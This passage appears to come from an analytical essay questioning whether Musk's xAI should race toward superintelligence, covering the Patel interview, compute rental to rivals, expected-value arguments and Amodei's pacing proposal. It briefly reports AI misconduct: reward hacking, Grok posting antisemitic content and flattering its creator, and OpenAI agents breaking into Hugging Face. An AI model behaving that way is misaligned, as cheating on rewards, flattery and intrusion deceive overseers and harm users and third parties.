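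In February 2026, Patel also objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics, and nobody would have wanted them to become more and more powerful. Musk replied that people can do good physics inside a system they don't believe in, and mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. This reply rather supports Patel, because it means that someone can understand rockets accurately and still build them for a terrible government.

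Patel also asked why an AI should prefer humans to more interesting things it could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered this one better, saying that eliminating humanity would increase the number of robots only slightly, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. That is some reason for an AI to keep humans around, but not to keep eight billion of them or to treat them well.

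The hardest problem they discussed is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. As models become more capable, people may be unable to tell when a model has cheated. Musk said that "Reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. But a rocket that flies doesn't show whether the AI told the engineers the truth about everything else it did. Musk also wants tools that trace a model's errors to their origin inside the model. This seems more promising, and he credited Anthropic with good work on it. Asked why a Grok that was good at science would care about human consciousness, he said that these were only probabilities and "if you try, it's better than not trying". That is true for a company already building AI, but it is a weaker reason to start one, because his account of OpenAI suggests that starting an AI company has side effects.

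The claim that xAI's AI will be safer is a forecast about Musk's own company, so the best evidence is the company's past behavior. Shortly before the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI said it was removing them and would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Landymore, a critic of Musk, adds that Grok has called itself an incarnation of Hitler, ranted about white supremacist conspiracy theories, and praised its creator to a suspicious degree.

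Musk predicted in 2023 that an AI that said what it believed would attract criticism, so a defender could argue that some of the outrage was expected. The flattery of Musk is harder to defend, because a truth-seeking model shouldn't favour him. Offensive posts are also a poor measure of the danger Musk has in mind. OpenAI's agents, not Grok, broke into Hugging Face, but a weaker model has fewer ways to do harm, so having fewer incidents of that kind is weak evidence of what xAI would do with a model as strong as its rivals'. I can find nothing in the evidence to show that xAI is safer than other developers, although it doesn't show that xAI is the most dangerous one either.

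### Can xAI reach the front?

Musk himself has rated xAI's models behind Anthropic's. In July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI" and that the new Grok 4.5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time (NDTV's *Elon Musk Buries Beef With Frenemy, Calls Rival Obvious AI Leader*). Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială”* reports that he again described Anthropic as ahead at the Cursor meeting, and that some xAI engineers were using its Claude models for programming help. In November he said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Opus 5.5. People seldom understate their own products, so these assessments are some evidence that xAI is behind, though he gave no scores and independent tests would be better evidence.

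He has also been wrong about who would lead. In 2025 he wrote that winning was "never in the set of possible outcomes" for Anthropic. A year later he admitted, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic."

Musk's latest forecast implies that xAI will be about four months behind Anthropic. Anthropic introduced Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Musk expects Grok 5 to surpass it between 10 January and 10 February 2027. The true gap is probably larger, because Grok 5 has already missed its first target date by most of a year and Anthropic reserves stronger models for demanding work. It released two of them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the day before Musk's post, according to IBTimes UK.

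To draw level in $T$ months from four months behind, xAI has to make $T+4$ months of progress in that time. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 13 months from now, xAI has to move

$$\frac{13+4}{13} \approx 1.31$$

times as fast as the leader. If it arrives at the end of 2030, the figure is only 1.08. Musk's case therefore pulls in two directions. An early date makes it urgent for someone to act, but leaves xAI less time to catch up. A late date gives xAI a better chance, but also gives everyone time to find an alternative to racing.

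If superintelligence arrives soon and xAI is still behind, xAI will have added to the competition without deciding what values the first superintelligence has. Musk told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese companies would lead at some point, because China has far more electricity than America.

When Patel asked for xAI's plan to win, Musk replied that "the way that Tesla solved self-driving is the way to do it". Tesla had then been offering rides without a monitor for only a few weeks. If xAI follows Tesla's path, Tesla's self-driving record is a direct guide to how long the plan may take, and that record is the weakest part of Musk's case.

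Patel also asked how xAI, with revenue reportedly around $1 billion, could keep up with OpenAI at $20 billion and Anthropic at $10 billion. Musk answered that a "digital human", an AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer, would give xAI access to trillions of dollars of revenue. He said he would be surprised if the digital human had not been solved by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, AI still fails at much of the work people do at computers.

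The best support for Musk's optimism is how quickly SpaceX builds data centres. He says it can bring one online in eight or nine months, against about two and a half years for competitors (Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*). The figure for competitors is his own, but the one for SpaceX is believable, since the first cluster at Colossus 2 was running a little over seven months after SpaceX bought the building. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and plans to add roughly 10 more in 2027. That plan may well slip, as his 1.5-gigawatt forecast for Colossus 2 did, but even half of it would be nearly three times the September capacity.

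But SpaceX rents much of this capacity to the companies it is racing. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, and Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, bringing the combined total to roughly $48 billion a year. Building data centres quickly will put xAI in front only if computing capacity decides who leads, and in that case Musk is renting that advantage to his competitors.

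Musk could get out of this dilemma by using the rent to fund xAI's own research and having SpaceX take back the capacity when the contracts end, or sooner under their 90-day termination clauses. But he has given up some of that leverage by promising never to cut Anthropic off in a way that would hurt it badly. For now, his construction skill is speeding up the company he describes as the leader, which is roughly what he says happened with OpenAI.

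### A small chance of a large benefit

A defender of xAI could concede most of this and still argue that Musk should race. Even a small chance of making superintelligence safer might be worth a great deal, because so many lives are at stake. Suppose xAI has a 10% chance of being in front when it matters, and that its being in front would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%. The expected reduction is

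$$0.10 \times 2 = 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 8 billion people alive, that is 16 million lives in expectation. It would be silly to reject such a benefit just because it is unlikely.

But the harm from racing is multiplied by the same 8 billion. xAI helps only if it gets to the front, but it adds to the pressure on other laboratories whether or not it does. If that pressure raises the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, racing causes 24 million deaths in expectation and prevents 16 million. Nobody can estimate either effect to within a few tenths of a point. High stakes make it more important to get the answer right, but they aren't a reason to race rather than stay out.

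The argument would be stronger if Musk could show that xAI could do good without winning the race. xAI might develop a safety technique and give it to everyone. He could also try to improve the outcome without building a competing model, by funding safety research or attaching conditions to the computing capacity he rents out. In 2023 he described the choice as being a spectator or a participant, which leaves out these possibilities.

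### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted the industry to increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees at leading laboratories, then coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

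Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right." Two days later President Trump dismissed the idea behind the proposal as a "sick conspiracy". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it by 17 September, and argues that Musk gave up nothing by endorsing the proposal.

Supporting a slowdown while racing isn't necessarily hypocritical. A country can want a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until the others sign, and Musk's position in 2023 was much like that. But someone who sincerely holds this position should be able to name the terms on which he would slow down. Musk's three words contained no specific commitment, whereas Altman made at least one. Because Musk controls SpaceX, he couldn't have blamed its other shareholders for stopping him from making one.

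Nothing he has announced since then suggests a slowdown at xAI. The company released Grok 4.7 later that month and still aims to overtake Opus 5.5 with Grok 5. SpaceX still plans its expansion for 2027. xAI has fallen behind its monthly release schedule, but Musk attributed the extra time for Grok 4.8 to the software rewrite, according to The News International.
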